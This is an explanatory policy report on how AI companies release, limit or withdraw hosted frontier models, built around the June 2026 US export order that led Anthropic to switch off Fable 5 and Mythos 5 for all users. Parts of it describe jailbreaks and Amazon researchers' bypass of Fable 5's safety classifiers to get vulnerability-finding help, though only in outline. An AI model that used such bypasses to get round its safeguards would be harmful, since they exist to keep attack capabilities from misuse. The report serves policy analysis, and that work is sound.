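# How AI companies decide to release, withhold or withdraw models when governments can restrict access

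## Hosted models, stages of release and the legal tools that can cut access

A company that has trained an AI model has to decide who may use it. It can sell the model to everyone, offer it to a few chosen users or keep it in-house, and it can later withdraw it from existing customers. These decisions matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability then available, because the skills that make them useful to programmers can also help someone break into computer systems.

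In June 2026 the US government intervened twice in how AI companies release models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, limited a new model to a small group at the government's request. No US statute sets out when the government may order a company to cut off access or ask it to limit a release. People who agree that frontier models can be dangerous still disagree about who should make the final decision on releasing them.

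### Why a company can withdraw only a hosted model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, billions of them in a large model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on the servers of the provider or a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet, the model runs on those servers, and only the answers come back. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the provider can therefore end everyone's access by no longer answering requests. Anthropic did so within hours in June.

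A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off access to the model. It can take down the download page, but copies on other people's machines will keep working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk from published weights as irreversible, and adds that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, which offers some protection, but anyone can rent computing power.

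Hosting gives a company control over a model only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, hosted at first and downloadable later. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release. Switching a model off also does not take back what users have already got from it, such as working attack code.

### The ladder of release

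In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the generative models of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model), downloadable weights, and full openness, where the training data and other components are also public. The more open a system is, the better outsiders can audit it and the harder it is to control misuse. The disputes of 2026 mostly concern hosted models, where the technical route matters less than who gets access. On that basis, a company can choose among five levels of access.

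At the most restricted stage of release, only the developer uses the model, and outsiders may not even know that it exists. The model can still be useful to the developer. According to the Singapore Consensus, developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work.

At the next stage, the company gives access only to partners it has selected. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which gave firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities with little human help. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme, notes that outside researchers had no access to the model and had to work with public ones.

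The next stage is access for vetted users, in which the company sets criteria and people apply. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes such a scheme, which the company was expanding in April 2026 to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. Applicants prove their identity, and those in the highest tiers can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI warned that it might restrict customers whose use it cannot see, such as those who reach the model through another company's platform. Access for named partners and access for vetted users are both forms of limited release.

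General release opens the model to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms. Anthropic sells its current top public model this way, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model as available to subscribers, to developers, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Publishing the weights is the most open stage of release, and the only one a company cannot reverse.

Companies can widen access to a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months and studied possible harms along the way. Companies can also offer the same model at two levels of access at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally with strong safeguards, but gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Companies therefore choose a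 level of access for a model together with its safeguards, and weak safeguards can undo that decision.

### The steps back down

Pre-release testing will miss some dangers, and users find new ways to extend what a model can do after release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early account of how a company can respond. They covered only hosted models because they considered the same measures "largely unenforceable" for openly published ones.

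Often the mildest step is to block some uses. The company can filter out dangerous answers such as code that looks like malware, cut the model off from outside tools, or forbid customers to build it into high-stakes applications. It can also block some users, with either a blocklist of known abusers or an allowlist that admits only approved customers. Rate limits cap the number of requests in a given time, which slows any harm that depends on volume. The last resort is full shutdown, which according to O'Brien and colleagues can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review approves.

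A company can combine these steps. In one hypothetical case, people use a company's model to run a campaign to destabilise a small country, and the company reinstates a cap on prompts per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers have learned to defeat a model's filters. The company considers keeping access open for trusted customers but cuts off everyone, because the attackers could break into trusted accounts.

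A narrow restriction works only if the company can tell its users apart. The government's June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so all users lost access.

In 2023 there were few examples of a company fully shutting down a model. O'Brien and colleagues cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Microsoft shut down after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta's Galactica, which Meta withdrew after three days because it made things up. Few products depended on either. The worry was that companies would hesitate to shut down a model that many products depended on, because customers' applications would break and the customers might go to a competitor. Anthropic has since shut down Fable 5, a commercial model with far more users, but the model had been out for only three days and Anthropic was acting under an order. The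 episode is therefore weak evidence on whether a company would voluntarily withdraw a model that its customers had built on for a year.

### Safety classifiers and jailbreaks

Safety classifiers do much of the routine blocking of dangerous uses. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. It backs up the training that teaches the model itself to refuse. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

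Deciding which requests to block is hard. A request to build a chain of software exploits is plainly dangerous, but a request to look for flaws in a program could come from an attacker or from the program's owner. Anthropic blocks both, and it deliberately blocks some other requests that are probably harmless to be surer of catching the harmful ones. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but annoys a larger number of honest programmers.

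A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and its importance depends on how much it unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, which may fall inside the safety margin and be of little use to an attacker, or may do real damage. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for that model, but the company suspected that no provider can make a model perfectly resistant and thought it likely that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks.

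These categories come from a company defending its own product. The industry has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so two parties can disagree about how serious the same one is. That judgement mattered for Fable 5 because its safeguards were what made it fit for general release. A severe enough jailbreak would have given an ordinary subscriber abilities that Anthropic meant for a few named partners.

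### Four legal tools

A *licence requirement* forbids a company to export an item without government permission. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system. The rules also cover "deemed exports": if a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country.

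An *"is informed" letter* imposes a licence requirement on one company as soon as it arrives, with no public rule beforehand. One BIS regulation, on exports that could serve foreign military intelligence, allows the bureau to do this "individually by specific notice" where it sees an unacceptable risk. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that the letters can cover previously uncontrolled items. BIS sent some to chip companies in 2022, before it issued a general rule on chip exports to China. Whether export law covers the use of a hosted model is disputed.

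*Voluntary review* is government testing before release that a company agrees to without being legally required to. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump ordered agencies to design a US scheme for this in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the scheme, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under a separate clause, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

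A *regulator's order to restrict or withdraw a product* comes from an authority that a statute has put in charge of a market, and it requires the seller to limit the product or stop selling it. The European Commission has had a power of this kind over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. Congress has not given any US agency such a power. An export licence is supposed to determine who may receive a product, while a withdrawal order is supposed to determine whether anyone may receive it. The events of June 2026 were so contentious partly because an export control had the effect of a withdrawal order.

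### Order, request or own choice

A model may be unavailable to the public because the government ordered the restriction, because the government asked for it, or because the company decided on it alone. Much of the later argument depends on which of these reasons applies.

The June shutdown followed a US government order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic complied while saying publicly that it disagreed. The government had named foreign nationals, but Anthropic chose a complete shutdown because it judged that nothing less would keep it within the law.

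On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote that it did this at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Fortune (2026) compared this with Anthropic's case and noted that OpenAI described its own as voluntary. It is hard to tell from outside how voluntary it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has said that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or pull it, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. If his account is right, OpenAI had just seen the government respond to Anthropic's refusal with an order.

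On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The pause shows that a company will sometimes withhold a model without being told to. Because withholding takes nothing from existing customers, the pause does not show whether the company would withdraw a model already on sale.

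People disagree about who should decide whether to release a model. One view is that the company should decide, because it knows its model and safeguards best, while the government may test and advise. OpenAI's discomfort with its own limited preview is closer to this view. Another view is that the government must be able to stop a release at once, because a dangerous model can do harm while officials are still writing rules. Sacks took a similar position when he defended the export order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

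The remaining view is that the government should be able to force a withdrawal, but only under a statute with published standards and a right of appeal. Amodei made a similar argument just before the June letter arrived. He wanted the release of models that fail high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed", as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and Rozenshtein doubts the letter met that condition. Anthropic could therefore fight the order without denying that some authority should be able to issue one.

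The three views differ on whether export law covers the use of a hosted model, how much danger should justify withdrawing a model, what a company owes the customers it cuts off, and whether accepting voluntary review protects a release from a later order.

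## The June 2026 export order and Anthropic's decision to switch two models off for everyone

All four disputes came up in one case, which ran from 9 June to 1 July 2026. The government ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, including Americans. Whether it had a better choice depends on the exact wording of the order and on how little the company knew about its users.

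### The launch and Amazon's report

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, came with the paid Pro, Max and Team subscriptions and some business plans, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including Apple. Both models cost the same.

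In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the government did not object when the company told it several times that Fable 5 was coming on 9 June. But trust over Mythos was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that the administration had approved for access to Mythos a few weeks earlier. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked it to.

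Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its models through the Amazon cloud. After Fable 5 launched, Amazon's researchers found a way past its safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. The finding reached the government on Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch. According to Herrera and Nolan, this happened almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and at their suggestion spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. But Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios adds that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

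### Friday 12 June

Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met on Friday morning to discuss Fable 5, then tried to reach Amodei. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for him around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. He took part in three calls and argued that the bypass was too specific to pose the risk they feared. The officials were not persuaded and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

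An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" and gave no details. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30pm, before the export order imposed a licence requirement. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model.

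Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written order arrived at 5:21pm by Anthropic's record, consistent with the times given in other accounts ("just after 5" and "about 5:30"). The licence requirement applied immediately, with no grace period. Anthropic had both models offline by about 10pm, about four and a half hours after the order arrived.

That evening Anthropic published a statement, the closest thing to a record of its decision. The company wrote that the "net effect" of the order was that it had to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance". It did not explain why an order about foreign nationals meant cutting off Americans. In most of the rest of the statement, Anthropic disputed the government's case, particularly the weight given to a bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

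Anthropic gave that explanation only on 30 June, when it cited the order's immediate effect and the lack of a reliable way to check nationality in real time. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, the company repeats the point about ensuring compliance and warns investors that similar government actions could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). These are Anthropic's own accounts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya reached much the same view in *Who pulls the plug*, which finds that the order's scope made selective compliance impractical.

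The legal risk is enough to explain Anthropic's decision. Switching the models off for everyone could also have put more pressure on the government than a partial shutdown, because it affected every American customer, but neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan report any sign of that motive.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, including Opus 4.8, the fallback for requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", a count of the people it was meant to reach. The number who had used it after three days on sale may have been far smaller.

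### The return, and how long the models were off

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. By Tuesday those talks had ended with the controls still in place. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, and they stayed in daily contact until the government gave way in two steps.

The first step, on 26 June, applied only to Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations on an attached list, Annex A, or to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100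 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained under export controls.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic posted a notice that day promising to begin restoring access the next day (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Lutnick confirmed the decision on X, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By then Anthropic had trained an extra classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own website, programming tools and developer platform. Anthropic promised only to restore access as quickly as possible for customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

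Sources say the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days, and both figures are defensible. The controls were in force for 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June. Users lost Fable 5 on 12 June and got it back on 1 July, 19 days later by date. The actual gap was about eighteen and a half days, since users lost access at around 10pm on 12 June and Bove's article, published at 12:20pm on 1 July, reports that the model was already back. The "two weeks" in Bove's headline is too short for Fable 5, but it fits Mythos 5, which the government cleared for the organisations on the list after exactly 14 days.

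### Whom the order covered

Lutnick's letter covered more people than the phrase "foreign nationals" suggests. The letter, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to get an individually validated licence (permission for a particular transaction) before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Without a licence, Anthropic could not serve an American living in Paris, who is at a foreign destination, or a French engineer living in Seattle, who is a foreign person. Taken literally, the letter left it free to serve only Americans inside the United States.

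Export rules generally do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so a German with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, while a German on a work visa could not. Checking passports alone would have misclassified green card holders.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the licence requirement applied to the models themselves, not to particular outputs. Anthropic therefore could not have complied by tightening a classifier so that foreign users got only harmless answers. Whether export law can apply to a hosted model in this way is disputed, but on the Friday evening Anthropic had to act as though it could.

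The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those working in the United States. Axios reported that it affected the company immediately, since many of its foreign-born staff need the models for their work. Anthropic could at least identify the affected employees, because US employers have to check their workers' right to work and keep the paperwork. But the order still hampered the company's response, since an engineer on a visa could not lawfully test a repair to Fable 5's safeguards on Fable 5 itself.

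### What a shutdown needed, and why a country block fell short

Anthropic could shut the models down the same evening by no longer answering requests for them, and it needed no information about anyone to do so. Once the models were off for customers and foreign staff, Anthropic could not breach the order further. But the licence requirement applied from the moment the letter arrived, and foreign users could still reach Fable 5 for more than four hours afterwards. On a strict reading, each use by a foreign user during that time needed a licence that Anthropic did not have.

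In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export attorney Dilyn Loveless explains why such a broad measure can appeal to lawyers. In the reading most favourable to the government, Loveless calls a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move" because it stops the deemed export first and leaves the technical argument for later. Loveless is describing the government's order, but a company just threatened with prosecution can reason the same way about its customers.

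Blocking by country would have been nearly as quick. A provider can estimate a request's location from its internet address, and Anthropic already blocked its models in countries the US treats as adversaries. It could have extended that block to every country except the United States within hours. Americans in the United States would have kept Fable 5, and Anthropic would have met the part of the order about foreign destinations, except for users who disguise their location.

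But an internet address doesn't show a user's nationality. A Canadian student in Boston and an Indian programmer in San Francisco connect from American addresses, and the order covered both. A country block would have let all such users through. Because the letter named deemed exports, Anthropic would have known it had such users and could hardly have called the breaches accidental.

### Checking nationality, with a worked example

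Anthropic could in principle have asked each user in the United States to prove their nationality. A tick box could have gone live that night, but anyone could have ticked it. A real check needs documents. An ordinary driving licence shows identity and address but not citizenship, so the company would have needed passports, birth certificates or immigration papers, and people or software to examine them. OpenAI's scheme for vetting security workers shows that a company can verify thousands of identities, but checking both identity and citizenship for all of Fable 5's users in the United States would have taken weeks at least.

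Some mistakes would have remained, and each one could count as a violation. BIS's *Penalties* page puts the maximum administrative fine at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has the same figure. It normally rises with inflation every year, but Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that the 2025 amount still applies because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data. The fixed sum is the higher limit for any transaction worth less than $187,237, including a subscription of a few dollars a month.

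Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic blocks every foreign country and still has one million users in the United States, one in ten of whom is a foreign national. If the check wrongly passes 1% of those foreign nationals, the expected number of people served in breach of the order is 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01, or 1,000.

| Foreign users the check misses | People served in breach | Maximum fine, one violation per person | Maximum fine, ten violations per person |
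|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | $1.87 billion | $18.7 billion |
| 1% | 1,000 | $374 million | $3.74 billion |
| 0.1% | 100 | $37 million | $374 million |

The last column is there because nobody has settled whether to count violations by person, session or request when the export is the use of a hosted model. Someone who uses Fable 5 for work can send hundreds of requests in a day. To expect fewer than one breach among these 100,000 foreign users, Anthropic would have needed a check that missed fewer than one in 100,000 of them.

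These are maximums, and BIS can settle for far less, particularly with a company that made an honest effort. It might never have pursued a few hundred mistaken approvals. But Anthropic could not count on leniency from a government that had just threatened it with civil and criminal penalties. It would also have lost customers. At the same 1% error rate, the check would have wrongly locked out 9,000 of the 900,000 Americans in the example.

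BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which is a harsher penalty than a fine. If serving a hosted model abroad is an export, as the government assumed in its letter, a denial could have threatened Anthropic's foreign sales of all its models, including those the order didn't cover.

### Business customers and cloud resellers

Business customers posed a harder problem than individual subscribers. When a business builds a model into its own software, Anthropic sees the requests coming from that business but usually cannot tell which person is behind them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that a deemed export could happen through a customer's internal tool, an automated agent or any other system that passes prompts to a controlled model, if a foreign employee or contractor can use it even indirectly. For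 example, a hospital in Ohio might not know that its scheduling software uses Fable 5, or that a contractor in Manila maintains the software.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their clouds, and smaller firms resold it to their own customers. Each reseller would have had to run the nationality check on its own users, and Anthropic would have had to trust the result. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all users rather than check their nationality, and told them it did not know if or when access would return, according to Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to make sure that no provider was still routing their requests to a suspended model by another path, and to watch for software that automatically adopts the newest model.

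Anthropic could have avoided some of these difficulties by serving only US organisations that it had verified and that promised to keep their foreign staff from using the model. Employers would then check nationality, which they are best placed to do because they know their own workforce. For Fable 5, this would still have required new contracts with thousands of firms and excluded individual subscribers. It was much more realistic for Mythos 5, because every user belonged to an organisation that Anthropic had individually chosen. The remaining risk would have come from those organisations' foreign staff, who are numerous at large technology firms and banks.

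### A licence, a refusal or a lawsuit

Lutnick's letter set out how to apply for a licence, so the government had described a lawful way to keep the models in use. But *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, notes that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the affected foreign nationals. An application can name a customer, a country and a use, which makes it hard to write one for a subscription service whose future customers are unknown.

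Anthropic did not know how long the Commerce Department would take to answer a licence application or what would persuade it. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked Lutnick for the criteria, the timeline and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An applicant has to keep the product from foreign persons while it waits, so Anthropic would still have had to cut off access in some form if it had applied. In the end, the government brought the models back by removing the licence requirement in two June decisions, first for some users and then for all.

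Anthropic could have refused without any preparation by leaving the models running and challenging the government to enforce the order. But knowingly breaking the order would have made the export violation a criminal matter rather than a civil one. The maximum penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison, which executives can face personally, and a $1 million fine. The cloud companies would have had to consider their own liability and might have dropped the models regardless of what Anthropic did.

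Earlier that afternoon, before the letter arrived, the government was only asking, and Anthropic could refuse without breaking an export order. If it had agreed, customers would still have lost both models, but Anthropic could have decided when to bring them back, and its foreign staff could have kept using them in the meantime. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The source said this after the fact, and nobody can check it. Still, Anthropic turned down the request without knowing what would follow, and the order left it worse off than agreeing would have.

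Anthropic could also have sued. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group on AI law, told Herrera and Nolan that the export order was "on very shaky legal ground". But filing a case does not suspend an order. Anthropic would have had to obey until a judge stepped in, so a lawsuit, like a licence application, could not have replaced a cut-off.

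One customer did sue. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, had taken its complaint to court by 24 June. According to MLex's summary (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export and emergency law, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. The Commerce Department lifted the controls about a week later. Litigation was therefore slower than negotiation in this case, although a suit filed by Anthropic over the first weekend might have moved faster.

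Legion also shows why it would have been hard to separate American customers from foreign ones. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* mentions that Legion's staff includes Canadians in Canada. An exemption for US companies would have covered Legion but still left some of its employees without access.

### Whether the clearance of 26 June shows that a narrower cut-off was possible

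Two weeks after the shutdown, Anthropic was preparing to serve Mythos 5 to a list of named American organisations while everyone else waited. This looks like proof that it could have done so all along, and the technical facts support that reading. Mythos 5 had no anonymous users, Anthropic controlled access one organisation at a time, and by its own source's account it had already cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. Keeping the American partners connected on the night of 12 June and dropping the others would have been technically routine.

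The letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to draw up a list of organisations and lifted the licence requirement for their foreign employees. Under the original order, a bank with one Indian citizen on its security team could not have given that person access to Mythos 5 without a breach. Two weeks later, a bank on the list could do so. This change made the narrower cut-off legally workable for most partners.

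A few partners could probably have continued under the original wording. Some defence contractors already keep teams of US citizens for export-controlled work, and government staff with security clearances are normally citizens. Anthropic could have asked such partners to certify that no foreign person would use the model, and reconnected them within days. Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic did not try to separate users by nationality, and Anthropic has not said publicly whether it considered this smaller step. The failure to reconnect these partners is the most reasonable criticism of the blanket shutdown, because they were using the model to find holes in their own defences. The criticism applies from about the second or third day, since the order was already in force on the Friday evening and there was no time then to collect certificates.

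The clearance reflects more on the government. Annex A didn't depend on anything learned after 12 June, except perhaps the assurances Anthropic gave in the talks. Officials had reviewed a list of 111 Mythos organisations some weeks before, so they could have attached a list of exempt American partners to the first letter. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it, and had found the safeguards appropriate for trusted partners. The models were off for the two weeks of that review, which might have taken as long if they had stayed on.

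The order of the two steps is also odd if the bypass was the main concern. Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards of Fable 5, yet Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first. For four days Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use the less protected version of the model but not the more protected one. This makes sense only if the government was judging Mythos 5 by its users and Fable 5 by its safeguards. For Mythos 5, it could inspect a list of a hundred organisations and remove any it distrusted, which Lutnick reserved the right to do at any time. It had no such list for Fable 5, and it lifted the controls on that model for all users at once.

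## The view that the company should decide

On one view, government officials may test a model and warn the company about what they find, but the company should make the final decision on whether to release it, restrict it or take it down. AI companies were considering who would use a model and what safeguards it had well before the government did so in June. OpenAI leaned toward this view that month, when it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request but had misgivings about doing so.

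### What a developer knows, and how fast it can act

A developer tests its model before anyone outside sees it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that in April Anthropic published a 244-page model card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not selling. As far as public accounts show, the officials who restricted Fable 5 in June had much less information. They had Amazon's report of one bypass, calls from several other companies and an afternoon on the phone with Amodei.

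But Anthropic apparently didn't know about that bypass either until Amazon's researchers found it within two days of the launch. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, points out that easily bypassed safeguards would expose the public to the risks that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.

The argument for letting the company decide is stronger on speed. A company can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, and can make smaller corrections almost as fast. After launching Fable 5 on a Tuesday, Anthropic needed no agency's approval to change how it handled certain requests. By Thursday, Fortune (2026) reported, it was changing its practice of quietly downgrading them, which had drawn criticism.

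A company can also repair a safeguard while keeping the model available. One method, which Anthropic described in 2025, is to generate artificial jailbreaks that resemble a newly discovered one and train a new classifier on them. Anthropic also responded to Amazon's bypass by adding a classifier. The export order was less targeted because it covered the whole model. But that is a fault of export controls, and Congress could authorize an agency to order a repair instead.

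A company also has a financial reason not to withdraw a useful model over a trivial flaw, because it can lose revenue and customers by doing so, while officials don't face that loss. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models when OpenAI scrapped a planned release in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

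The company bears all the losses from withholding a model but only part of the harm from releasing it. If someone uses the model to hack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore release too readily, even if it understands its model perfectly. Lawsuits can make the company pay for some of the harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants to keep that liability but thinks it cannot solve the problem alone (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

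### R Street's argument about physical goods

Even someone who distrusts the companies might leave the decision with them if the government's tools don't work. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument about the June order, writing that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number, assess where the buyer stores it and visit later to check how the buyer is using it. With a hosted model, they have no item to trace or site to visit. Users sign up with an email address and a form that doesn't ask their nationality, and they can hide their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. The order also didn't stop Americans from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

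Much of R Street's argument holds against selective control of a hosted model, such as sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do reliably either. It hardly counts against a complete shutdown, because a hosted model can be cut off at the servers it runs on. The Commerce Department sent one letter, and by midnight no customer anywhere could use either model.

The argument that users can pass a model's answers to outsiders also counts against the companies' own limited releases. An employee of an approved partner can do this just as easily as an American subscriber can. If such leaks make a restriction worthless, Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes for vetted users are worthless too. But a leaky restriction probably still slows people down, and the question is whether the delay justifies the burden on everyone else.

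R Street also complains of uneven treatment, saying the technique behind the order worked on other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that the government left alone. It warns that any administration could now use such orders "against any lab, model, or company that becomes inconvenient". These are good reasons to publish criteria for the orders, but they justify leaving the decision with companies only if officials can't write useful criteria or won't follow them.

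### What the companies have held back

The best-known case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in April not to release generally because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company then considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon's cloud business, still got access. On 2 June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the project was expanding to around 200 organisations, with partners in more than 15 countries. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

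In the April statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic also said that a wider release would require safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to try first on a less risky Opus model. It planned to release other models of Mythos Preview's class, but not Mythos Preview itself. It released Fable 5 less than three months later. Anthropic made the decision to restrict Mythos Preview, although by the June dispute the administration had approved a list of Mythos users. Anthropic alone judged when the safeguards were good enough for Fable 5.

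OpenAI took a different approach on 7 May, when it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. Neowin reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the model a week earlier and promised to work out access with the government and the wider industry. OpenAI still made the decision. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) bases access on who the applicant is, how well they protect their account and whether they have permission to test the systems in question.

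OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5, which was already on general release. If a security team wants to test a published software flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write the attack code but offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. Verified defenders can get GPT-5.5 to write the code and try it in their own test environment. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live system that the team has permission to attack. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying identities, limiting use to approved purposes and spotting misuse. It gave no date and no measure of how much better it must get.

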